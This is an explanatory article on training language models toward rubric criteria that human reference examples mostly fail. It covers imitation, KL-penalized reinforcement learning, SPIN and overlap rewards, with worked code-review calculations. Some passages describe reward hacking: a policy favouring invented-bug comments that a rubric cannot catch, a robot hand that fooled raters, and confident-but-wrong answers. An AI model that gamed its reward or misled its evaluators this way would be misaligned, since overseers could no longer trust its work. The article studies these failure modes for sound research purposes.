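# Training AI models toward quality criteria that human examples mostly fail

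## Human examples, rubrics and reward models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train such a model for a particular task in two stages. The model first imitates examples. It then produces its own outputs, and an automatic score determines which of them it should produce more often. Researchers have trained models in both ways for summarization and for code review, in which programmers comment on a colleague's change before it enters a shared codebase.

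The examples in the first stage often come from people, and the score in the second may come from a list of explicit quality criteria. If much of the human work scores badly on those criteria, the first stage trains the model toward outputs that the second stage penalizes. How a developer should respond depends on whether the problem is in the examples, the match between the examples and the task, or the criteria.

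### The two jobs of a human reference

A human reference is a human-written output, such as a summary or a review comment, used as a training target that the model learns to reproduce or as a yardstick that people or programs compare the model's output against. The same text often serves as both. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then asked hired labelers whether they preferred the models' summaries to the users'.

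Programs make the comparison with less labor by using an overlap metric, which counts the words an output shares with the reference. The two best known are BLEU, which measures how much of the output's wording appears in the reference, and ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. Both depend on the reference being good. If the reference comment on a piece of code is "remove this line", an output that correctly explains a deadlock shares almost no words with it and scores close to zero. A weak reference can therefore do harm both in training, where the model learns to copy it, and in evaluation, where better outputs get low scores for differing from it.

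References also differ in origin. A scraped reference was written for another purpose, such as the highlights above a news article or a remark in a pull request (the thread where programmers discuss a proposed change). A commissioned reference was written for the task by someone following instructions. The Reddit summaries are scraped. The people who wrote them were addressing other Reddit users and had no instructions about what a good summary should contain.

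### Imitation, comparison and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a reference $y$, and training makes each token of the reference more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does this by minimizing $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that pretraining, the earlier stage on large amounts of general text, uses the same calculation, except that in fine-tuning the prompt's tokens do not count toward the loss. This loss does not measure quality. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to put probability on every example, including the bad ones. Lambert reports that human datasets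 of about ten thousand examples were among the best soon after ChatGPT appeared, but that large synthetic datasets, which other models write, now work best on most tasks.

A reward model is trained on comparisons between texts instead of a single correct text. People see two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, for the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one, and the model learns to give each output a score $r$ that predicts their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, so a reward model has no natural pass mark. For their reward model of Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at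 the average score of the human references, so a positive score meant that a summary scored higher than the average reference.

Reinforcement learning uses a score of this kind to change the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs, and they call its state before this stage the starting policy. The policy writes outputs, a reward model or some other scorer rates them, and the algorithm makes the better-rated outputs more probable and the worse-rated ones less so. No human reference has to take part in this step. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

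$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favors texts that were unlikely under the starting policy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and discourages texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. This guards against over-optimization, in which the trained score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The starting policy has usually been trained to imitate human references, so the penalty also preserves some of their influence in the second stage.

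### The rubric reward

A reward model gives a number without reasons. A rubric sets the reasons out beforehand: it is a list of explicit quality criteria, usually weighted, against which somebody or something scores an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count the ability to inspect and adjust individual criteria among the main attractions of the method. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an output meets:

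$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. The value of $c_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. The formula follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions.

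The judge, a language model, supplies the values of $c_i$ by deciding whether an output meets each criterion. In other set-ups, it decides which of two outputs is better. In the version that matches the formula, the judge checks each criterion separately. The prompt that *DR Tulu* (2025) gives for training a research assistant is typical. It includes the question, the response and one criterion, and instructs the judge to disregard every other quality of the answer. The judge returns a score from 0 to 2, which the training code then halves. Gunjal and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so separate checking takes about 120 decisions per prompt. Using people for this would be too expensive, since Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more and a judgment from an AI model at less than a cent.

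Suppose a rubric for code review comments has four criteria of equal weight. A programmer puts a line that empties a cache, a store of recently fetched data, inside a loop that processes customer orders. A reviewer writes, "why do we need this?" A fuller comment might read, "This call empties the cache on every pass through the loop, so each order triggers a new database query. Move it below the loop."

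| Criterion | "why do we need this?" | Fuller comment |
|---|---|---|
| Names the problem | 0 | 1 |
| Says why it matters | 0 | 1 |
| Proposes a fix | 0 | 1 |
| Is brief | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric reward | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The code, the rubric and the fuller comment were invented for illustration, but real datasets contain comments much like the short question. The scores depend on choices that the table does not show. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. If a developer used those weights and called the first criterion essential, the next two important and brevity optional, the short question would score 0.3 out of 2.7, or 0.11. With equal weights, a lenient judge might accept that the question points at a problem and give it 0.5. No criterion covers whether the comment is true, so a judge that failed to check the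 code could give full marks to a fluent remark about a bug that does not exist.

Other versions of the rubric reward combine criteria differently. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations, has criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the scorer adds up the points for every criterion the response meets, divides by the total positive points available, and raises any negative result to zero. Harmful advice can therefore cancel points gained elsewhere. Gunjal and colleagues mostly avoid negative points by phrasing pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). They also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns one rating from 1 to 10. It scored better overall than the weighted sum but is less transparent, because nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

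### Two senses of failing

"Human work fails the rubric" can mean that a reference scores below a fixed threshold. In *DeepCRCEval*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) had evaluators score real review comments from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including readability, explanation and actionability, and treated anything below 6 as poor. After further checks of category, tone and context, they found only 3% of the comments in one dataset and 8% in another fit to serve as references. The result depends on the rubric, the evaluators and the threshold, not on what any model can write.

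The phrase can also mean that a reference scores below the model's own outputs. This comparison needs no pass mark, and it can be made without a rubric by asking people which text they prefer. The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study preferred the best models' summaries to the original Reddit summaries. The result depends on the model, so a reference that was better than anything a model could write one year may lose to a newer model the next.

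An example can easily fail in one sense but not the other. On the four-criterion rubric, with a threshold of 0.6, a comment that scores 0.75 passes but is still worse than those of a model whose comments score 1.0. A comment that scores 0.25 fails, yet it could improve a model whose comments have all scored 0 so far. The threshold is more useful for describing the quality of a dataset, but the comparison with a given model's outputs matters more when deciding whether further imitation would help that model or hold it back.

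### Three readings of a failure

In either sense, a low score could mean that the examples are poor, that they were written for a different task, or that the rubric is wrong. Each explanation predicts different results and requires a different fix.

If the examples are poor, the people who need the work should agree with the rubric's scores. In a blind comparison, developers should find the higher-scoring comment more useful, and readers should learn more from the higher-scoring summary. The low-scoring references should also have been of little use where they first appeared. The remedy is to filter the references, pay for better ones, or use the rubric reward to train the model to surpass them.

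If the examples were written for a different task, they should have worked well enough in their original setting and should fail mainly on criteria that were met there in some other way. Lu and colleagues argue this about "why do we need this?", a question from their sample of real comments. When a human reviewer asks it, the author replies, and the two of them find the reason or the mistake. The automated reviewers they studied post one comment and stop, so the same question gives the author nothing to act on. Filtering is a limited remedy because few of the scraped comments may suit the new task. A developer would do better to commission reference comments for that task or build a reviewer that can continue the conversation.

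If the rubric is wrong, qualified readers should prefer the references despite their low scores, and even references commissioned from experts should fail. Training should raise the rubric reward without making the outputs more useful. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) interpret their own results as evidence of a faulty rubric. They removed sections from high-quality academic papers, had language models write replacements, and found that a standard model-written rubric scored the replacements above the originals every time. The rubric was a checklist of the paper's contents. It gave higher scores to sections that restated the whole paper and penalized the originals for details their authors had left out on purpose. The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher. This procedure relies on the assumption that the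 originals are better, so it cannot also provide evidence for that assumption.

The judge can also cause errors, since misapplying a sound rubric can produce the same low score as using a bad one. *RubricBench* (2026) separates the two causes by keeping the judge fixed and changing only the rubric. On safety questions, accuracy was about 25 to 30% with rubrics the models had generated themselves and above 90% with rubrics written by people. Some errors remained even with the human rubrics because the judges did not always apply them correctly. Fixing errors of this kind requires a better judge, but the rubric and references can stay the same.

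Even in a single case, the readings are not always easy to tell apart. Gunjal and colleagues include a chemistry question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and requests reasoning and examples. The reference answer is one sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. A language model wrote the rubric from this answer, which its instructions described as ideal. Yet the answer meets only the first of the six criteria with positive weights, scoring 5 points out of 24, or 0.21. It could be called a poor answer, since the question asked for an explanation and it gives none. But it would work well as an answer key and may have started as one. The rubric is also flawed, since one criterion requires an account of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers" copied from the question. The score is the same on every reading, so choosing between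 them would require knowing where the answer came from and whether a chemist would want what the other five criteria require.

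## Theory: how imitation and rubric rewards pull against each other

In the example above, the bare question "why do we need this?" earned a rubric reward of 0.25, and the full comment about the cache earned 1.0. Suppose a model can write only these two comments about the change, and nine in ten human references for changes of this kind are bare questions. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a perfect imitator would write the bare question with probability 0.9 and the full comment with probability 0.1. The calculations below start from this policy unless stated otherwise.

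Training on the rubric reward should make the full comment more probable. Imitation can work against this through the KL penalty, a loss that combines both objectives, preference labels, or a reward for resembling a reference. The calculations take the rubric's scores as given, but the effect of the pull toward the references depends on whether the rubric is sound. It limits improvement if the rubric is sound and limits the damage if the rubric is wrong.

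### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the developer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

while its probabilities add up to 1. The standard method, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step, adds a multiplier $\eta$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

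$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \eta = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this is the only maximum by rewriting the objective as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The first term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, and the second does not depend on $\pi$.

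The reward therefore reweights the starting policy rather than replacing it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compare this to updating a prior belief on new evidence, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They note that the Reddit summarization work uses this objective. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect.

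With two comments, the constant $Z$ cancels in the odds. Training multiplies the odds of the full comment over the bare one by $e^{(1.0-0.25)/\beta} = e^{0.75/\beta}$. A starting probability of 0.1 gives odds of 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.3$ the multiplier is 12.2, which raises the odds to about 1.35 to 1 and the probability to 0.58.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Full comment, starting at 0.1 | Full comment, starting at 0.001 |
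|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 12.2 | 0.58 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 1,808 | 0.995 | 0.64 |

The last column is for references where only one comment in a thousand is full. The rubric and both comments are unchanged, but a penalty that previously let the full comment become the more common one now leaves it at about one in eighty. To make the two comments equally likely, $\beta$ would have to fall from 0.34 to 0.11.

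A starting policy that varies too little can also make training unstable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing an imitation policy's average behavior at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance, then reducing how much the policy varied around that average. As the variation approached zero, the KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy exploded, as did the size of the updates, and performance worsened.

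### Why good outputs become hard to find

The formula describes the best policy, but a training run may never reach it, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes. If the full comment has probability $p$, a batch of $K$ outputs contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for the chance of a useful output. With sixteen outputs, the number Gunjal and colleagues sampled for each prompt, the chance is 81% at $p = 0.1$ and 1.6% at $p = 0.001$. When a batch has no full comment, every comment is bare and scores 0.25, so an algorithm that learns by comparing outputs learns nothing from that batch.

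*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a text game. In a typical puzzle, the player has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. The key usually works, but after two failures the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million games, varied how often those games showed the timely switch, and then applied reinforcement learning. When the switch appeared in one of 23 relevant decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

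A count made before training predicted which runs would succeed: the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. About 35 such groups gave a run even odds. More training could therefore make up for a behavior being rare. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions. If the same threshold applied to review comments, a run with groups of sixteen would reach it after about 43 groups from a starting probability of 0.1 and about 2,200 from 0.001. This is only a rough comparison because the threshold changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size even within the game. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that, in the worst case, training may need exponentially many steps when the starting model does little better than a uniform guess.

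A rubric makes the search easier because it gives partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes training a model on one competition mathematics problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A reward for the correct final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and one that also credited five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. When the experiment was repeated on a model first trained to avoid the correct answer, neither reward produced any correct answers, although the model's partial credit rose. In code review, a short comment that names the problem without explaining it would score 0.5 and could serve as an intermediate step, but a model that has mostly imitated bare questions may rarely write even that.

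Further imitation can make the shortage worse. Malladi and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of references the model already produces easily, which can take probability away from other useful outputs. Their method skips the references whose loss has fallen most since training began. On a seven-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of coding problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts by up to 16.8 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, single-attempt accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method selects references by how well the model has learned them, regardless of their quality.

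Poor references do not always have this effect. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted errors into worked solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate them. After imitation, average accuracy was 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, compared with 43.6% when the solutions were clean. Reinforcement learning then raised both to about 60%. Even in the worst of the 361 set-ups, where imitation had reduced accuracy almost to zero, final accuracy was within 1.83 points of that reached with clean solutions.

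The length of the runs may explain part of this recovery. Training lasted 40,000 steps with eight attempts at each. In the worst case, the reported accuracy implies that roughly one attempt in 5,000 was correct, but about 64 groups of eight would still have included a correct attempt. The corrupted solutions also kept their step-by-step layout, and Misra and colleagues suggest that the model learned this layout from imitation and the mathematics from the reward. A bare review question contains no false step, but it also gives the model no layout to imitate, because it doesn't show an explanation followed by a fix.

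### Combining both objectives in one loss

Instead of imitating first and using the reward later, a developer can do both at once by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log \pi(y)],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the human references and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. If $p$ is the probability of the full comment, the objective in the example is

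$$0.25 + 0.75p + \lambda\left(0.1\log p + 0.9\log(1-p)\right).$$

Setting its derivative to zero and clearing the fractions gives $0.75p^2 - (0.75-\lambda)p - 0.1\lambda = 0$. The positive solution is 0.23 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.88 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Equal weights ($\lambda = 1$) raise the probability of the full comment only from 0.10 to 0.23, although its reward is four times that of the bare comment.

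The mixed loss and the KL penalty respond differently when full comments are rare in the references. If only one reference in a thousand were full, the best policy under the mixed loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ would still write the full comment with probability 0.87. Under the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.3$, that probability would be 0.012. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for writing texts that the starting policy seldom wrote. The likelihood term instead penalizes it for no longer writing the texts in the dataset, and this penalty grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimal policy would still write the bare comment about 12% of the time, however long training lasted. The formula for the optimum also leaves out the difficulty of finding the full comment, which the policy would still have to discover by chance.

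Combining imitation with the reward can be worse than using the reward alone. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared three methods on mathematics problems for grades 3 to 5: reinforcement learning alone, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and both together with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. The third method gave the lowest reward, well below reinforcement learning alone. The paper concluded that some imitation updates do not help maximize the reward. The reward for these problems depends on a correct answer, so the interference can occur without a rubric that gives the references low scores.

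### A human reference among the model's outputs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt. Its usual measure of success is the advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. The basic update follows $A_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, so a positive advantage makes a text more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Some versions, including the one that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used, subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

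Suppose a developer adds the bare reference, which scores 0.25, to a group in which the policy's own comments score 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The four rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.280, so the reference has an advantage of $(0.25-0.625)/0.280 = -1.34$. Supervised fine-tuning on the same text follows $\nabla\log\pi$ with a weight of $+1$, so it raises the probability of the words that the rubric-based update lowers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage is $-0.375$, which weakens the rubric-based update but does not change its direction.

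Adding a reference makes more sense when the policy's own outputs are worse. If they all score 0, the average with the reference is 0.0625 and the reference's advantage is $+1.73$. A reference that scored 1.0 would also get $+1.73$, because the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, so training reinforces a weak example as strongly as an excellent one. As the model improves and its average score passes the reference's, the reference's advantage becomes negative and training pushes the model away from it.

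A policy trained on bare comments writes them itself, so the conflict arises even without human text in the group. Among ten outputs from the starting policy, we would expect nine bare comments and one full comment. The full comment would have an advantage of $+3.0$ and each bare one $-0.33$, so reinforcement learning would undo what the model had just learned from imitation.

### Preference labels that always favor the human text

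Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, is a method that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed for getting more out of an existing set of references. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes an output $y'$ for a prompt whose reference is $y$. Training then looks for a new policy $\pi$ that makes the following loss small:

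$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

The margin $m$ grows when the reference gains probability relative to the model's output. The strength parameter $\alpha$ limits how far each round moves the policy. The reference always counts as the preferred text, and no judge compares it with the model's output.

When the reference is bare and the output is full, this label contradicts the rubric. If the rubric rewards were the scores in a Bradley-Terry model, the bare comment would be preferred with probability $\sigma(0.25-1.0) = 0.32$, but SPIN treats that preference as certain. Any preference dataset that marks the human text "chosen" and the model's text "rejected" has the same fault wherever the model's text is better.

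Repeated rounds of SPIN bring the policy back to the references. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN settles only when the policy's distribution matches that of the data. In the ideal case, each round produces a policy proportional to $\pi_t(y)^{1-1/\alpha}q(y)^{1/\alpha}$. If a policy already writes the full comment with probability 0.88, but the full comment's share of the references is still 0.1, then with $\alpha = 2$ the probability falls to 0.47 after one round and 0.24 after two, and continues toward 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human-written targets caps the model's performance.

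The SPIN experiments took their references from UltraChat, whose conversations were generated with OpenAI's models, so they do not test that ceiling with human text. The paper nonetheless describes the data as human-annotated. SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, which shows that a model can gain by moving closer to examples better than its own outputs.

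Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found a further problem with SPIN. They tracked a "reward" for each text, $\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_t(y)$, which measures how much more or less probable the text has become since the previous round and is unrelated to a rubric score. The margin between the references and the model's outputs grew as intended, but both rewards fell, with the reward for the outputs falling faster. With $\alpha = 1$, for instance, if the log-probability of the reference drops by 1 and that of the output drops by 3, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy has become less likely to write either text.

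Wang and colleagues, who also used UltraChat, regard the decline as harmful because they assume the references are good. Their method, SPACE, trains the model to classify each text separately as real or generated, and it raised the references' reward. On a broader set of ten benchmarks, SPACE improved a model's average from 48.42 to 52.43, while SPIN peaked at 49.33 and then declined.

A drop in the probability of references that fail a rubric is not a reliable improvement, because the loss does not direct the lost probability toward better comments. In the example, the full comment is the labeled loser, and its probability falls faster than the bare comment's. SPACE would not solve this, because its optimum is also the distribution of the references, and it would hold the policy there more steadily.

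### Rewards for similarity to the reference

A developer can also use an overlap metric as the reward. The bare question has five words, the full comment has 24, and they share only the word "this". A common version of ROUGE, which counts matches in both directions, gives the full comment $2 \times 1/(5+24) = 0.07$ and an exact copy of the bare question 1.0, whereas the rubric ranks the full comment higher.

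With ROUGE as the reward and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.3$, the best policy would write the full comment with probability 0.005, down from 0.1. Averaging ROUGE and the rubric reward would still favor the bare comment, which would score 0.625 compared with 0.53 for the full one. The full comment scores higher only if ROUGE has less than about 45% of the weight. Metrics that compare meanings instead of words may penalize a good paraphrase less, but a copy of the reference would still normally get the top score. Once an output is better than the reference, improving it further cannot raise the score and may lower it.

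Rewarding similarity to a reference works better when the reference is the right answer. Clay and colleagues trained a model to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially wrote about 0.5% of the time. When they rewarded only outputs containing the full quotation, the rate rose to 10%. When they instead rewarded near misses using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts, it rose to nearly 50%. A model that had already practiced the quotation did worse with edit distance than with the stricter reward, probably because a close approximation received almost as much reward as the exact words.

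### What to do with references that fail

The most direct response is to drop the references and train on the rubric reward alone. This removes the pull toward bare comments, but also whatever the references taught about the form of an answer. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached 35% accuracy without imitation and 60.7% after the model imitated the full set of clean solutions. It reached 69.3% after the model imitated just eight three-line examples with nonsensical arithmetic. A developer who discards a large set of poor references might still need a few examples that show the intended layout. These results come from one small model and a task with checkable answers, and review comments have a less rigid format.

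Filtering keeps the references that score well. If a developer removed nine in ten of the bare comments from the example dataset, the full comment's share would rise from 0.10 to 0.53, and the best policy at $\beta = 0.3$ would write it with probability 0.93 instead of 0.58. But filtering leaves fewer and less varied references. At the rates Lu and colleagues found, 10,000 scraped comments would leave only 300 to 800. Filtering by the rubric also makes the references less useful for checking the rubric. If the rubric is wrong, both stages of training will contain the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

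A developer who needs more examples can have a model rewrite the weak ones, as the makers of some code review datasets have done. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to a model's own answers. It trained a "response improver" to bring those answers closer to ones from GPT-4 Turbo, then kept only the pairs in which a scoring model found a large improvement. After four rounds, one model's length-adjusted win rate on a test of general instructions rose from 6.6% to 34.0%. Because the target answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, the method passed on that model's standard of quality rather than a human one. Rewriting review comments also risks introducing false reasons, since a comment such as "why do we need this?" doesn't state what the reviewer suspected, and a model asked to supply the reason may invent one.

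Down-weighting keeps every reference in the data but gives poor ones less influence. If each reference counted in proportion to its rubric reward, the full comment's effective share would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. In a mixed loss, the developer can instead lower $\lambda$ for the whole dataset. Either way, rare but useful features of human writing stay in the data. But the weights depend on the rubric or on trial and error, and a weight low enough to let the policy surpass the references also protects it less against a faulty reward.

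The remaining option is to use the references only as a starting point, with little or no penalty for leaving them afterward. Misra and colleagues came close to this with a $\beta$ of 0.01, so small that a reward difference of 0.75 would multiply the odds by $e^{75}$. This option keeps the benefits of imitation for format and early exploration. It works less well when imitating the references makes good outputs too rare to find, and it gives up most of the protection that closeness to human text can provide later in training.

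To see how that protection works, suppose the model can also write a third comment, a fluent one about a nonexistent bug, which the example rubric has no criterion to catch. Reviewers rarely write such comments, so the starting policy gives the false comment a probability of 0.0001 and the true, full comment 0.0999. Both score 1.0. Under the KL penalty, the true comment remains 999 times as likely as the false one at every value of $\beta$, because equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged. Without the penalty, any split of probability between the two earns the same reward.

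The protection weakens if the false comment scores higher than the true one. If the false comment earns 1.0 and the true one 0.75, the true comment is still about 430 times as likely at $\beta = 0.3$ and about 80 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.03$, the false comment is four times as likely as the true one. Later experiments study policies that learn to exploit a rubric in this way.

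The explicit penalty may matter less than how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments in which a KL penalty let the policy gain more of the trained reward at a given distance, but no more of the true reward. Stopping training early had much the same effect. Neither method distinguishes rare good comments from rare bad ones. In the example, few reviewers write the full comment and even fewer write the false one, so a developer who raises $\beta$ to suppress the false comment also holds back the full one.

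## Theory: the case for aiming above human examples, and the case against

A rubric reward can push a model past its references, but this is useful only if higher scores still mean better work when the outputs are unlike anything in the human data. Researchers have given several reasons to think they can. Each reason assumes something about the people who judge, the errors in their work or the form of the reward, and some of these assumptions fit chess or driving better than writing.

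### What "better than human" can mean

"Above human examples" can mean above typical human work, above expert work, or above anything people could recognize as better. An output is above typical work if it is better than most of the examples in a dataset. The full comment about the cache meets that standard when nine in ten references are bare questions, although any competent programmer could have written it. A model's summaries meet a similar standard when labelers prefer them to those written by Reddit users.

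An output is above expert level if it is better than what specialists produce when they have enough time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks, where a program can check the results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion. No person would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. People could confirm its value afterward because a game of Go has a winner.

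If a piece of work were better than people could recognize, even experts who studied it would miss some of what made it better. Neither their ratings nor a rubric based only on their criteria could distinguish it from work that only seemed as good.

### Judging is easier than producing

If people can recognize good work that they could not have written, their judgments can be used to train a model to write it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, makes this argument from experience. The researchers found that annotators' written answers varied widely in quality, and that a model fine-tuned on them learned the poor answers along with the good ones. They also argued that such a model can't write better than the best annotators. When people compare two answers, they can give useful feedback "beyond their own writing competencies". Early in safety training, the model's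 answers were often more detailed than an average annotator's, so the team stopped collecting written answers after a few thousand and relied on comparisons.

The report's measurements support a weaker claim, because they show the worst answers disappearing as training continued. That would raise the average even if no answer beat the best human one. Longer, more detailed answers are also not always better.

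Leike and colleagues had already explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" could mean that it takes less labor or fewer insights. They make an exception for tasks with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, because someone who reads only "yes" has to work out the answer themselves to check it. Evaluating becomes easier again if the answer must come with an explanation, because checking an explanation usually takes less work than finding one.

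Code review has both kinds of answer. A programmer can check the full comment about the cache in a minute by seeing whether the call is inside the loop and counting the queries. A review that reports no problems is closer to a bare "yes", since a judge would have to review the change again to confirm it. Similarly, a judge can check each sentence of a summary against the source, but has to know the whole source to notice an omission.

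Even where judging is easier, people may do it badly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, and the raters could not tell the difference from the images. The same survey notes that models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong, which may improve their ratings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that evaluators who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it. For example, a reviewer who expects a model to understand the database may accept its explanation of a bug without checking it.

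Raters can sometimes certify quality above their own, just as a weak chess player can see who won a game between stronger players. Critics sometimes make the stronger objection that raters cannot do this, which is false as a general rule. But raters can only reward differences they can detect. If they can judge clarity but not whether a bug is real, training on their preferences will select for clarity and leave accuracy to chance, or reduce accuracy where inventing a clear explanation is easier than finding a true one.

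### Many criteria at once

A rubric can demand more than most people deliver without asking for anything unusual. Suppose it has ten criteria, and 70% of human outputs meet each one. If the criteria are independent, the share that meets all ten is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or about 2.8%. Nearly all human work then fails the full rubric, although most of it passes any single item. About one output in 35 meets everything, so a model that did so every time would be far above typical human work and still within human ability.

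The figure depends heavily on independence. In each row below, every criterion is still met by 70% of outputs.

| How the criteria vary together | Outputs that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| Half the writers meet each criterion 95% of the time, the others 45% | 30% |
| The same outputs meet every criterion | 70% |
| Every output fails exactly three | 0% |

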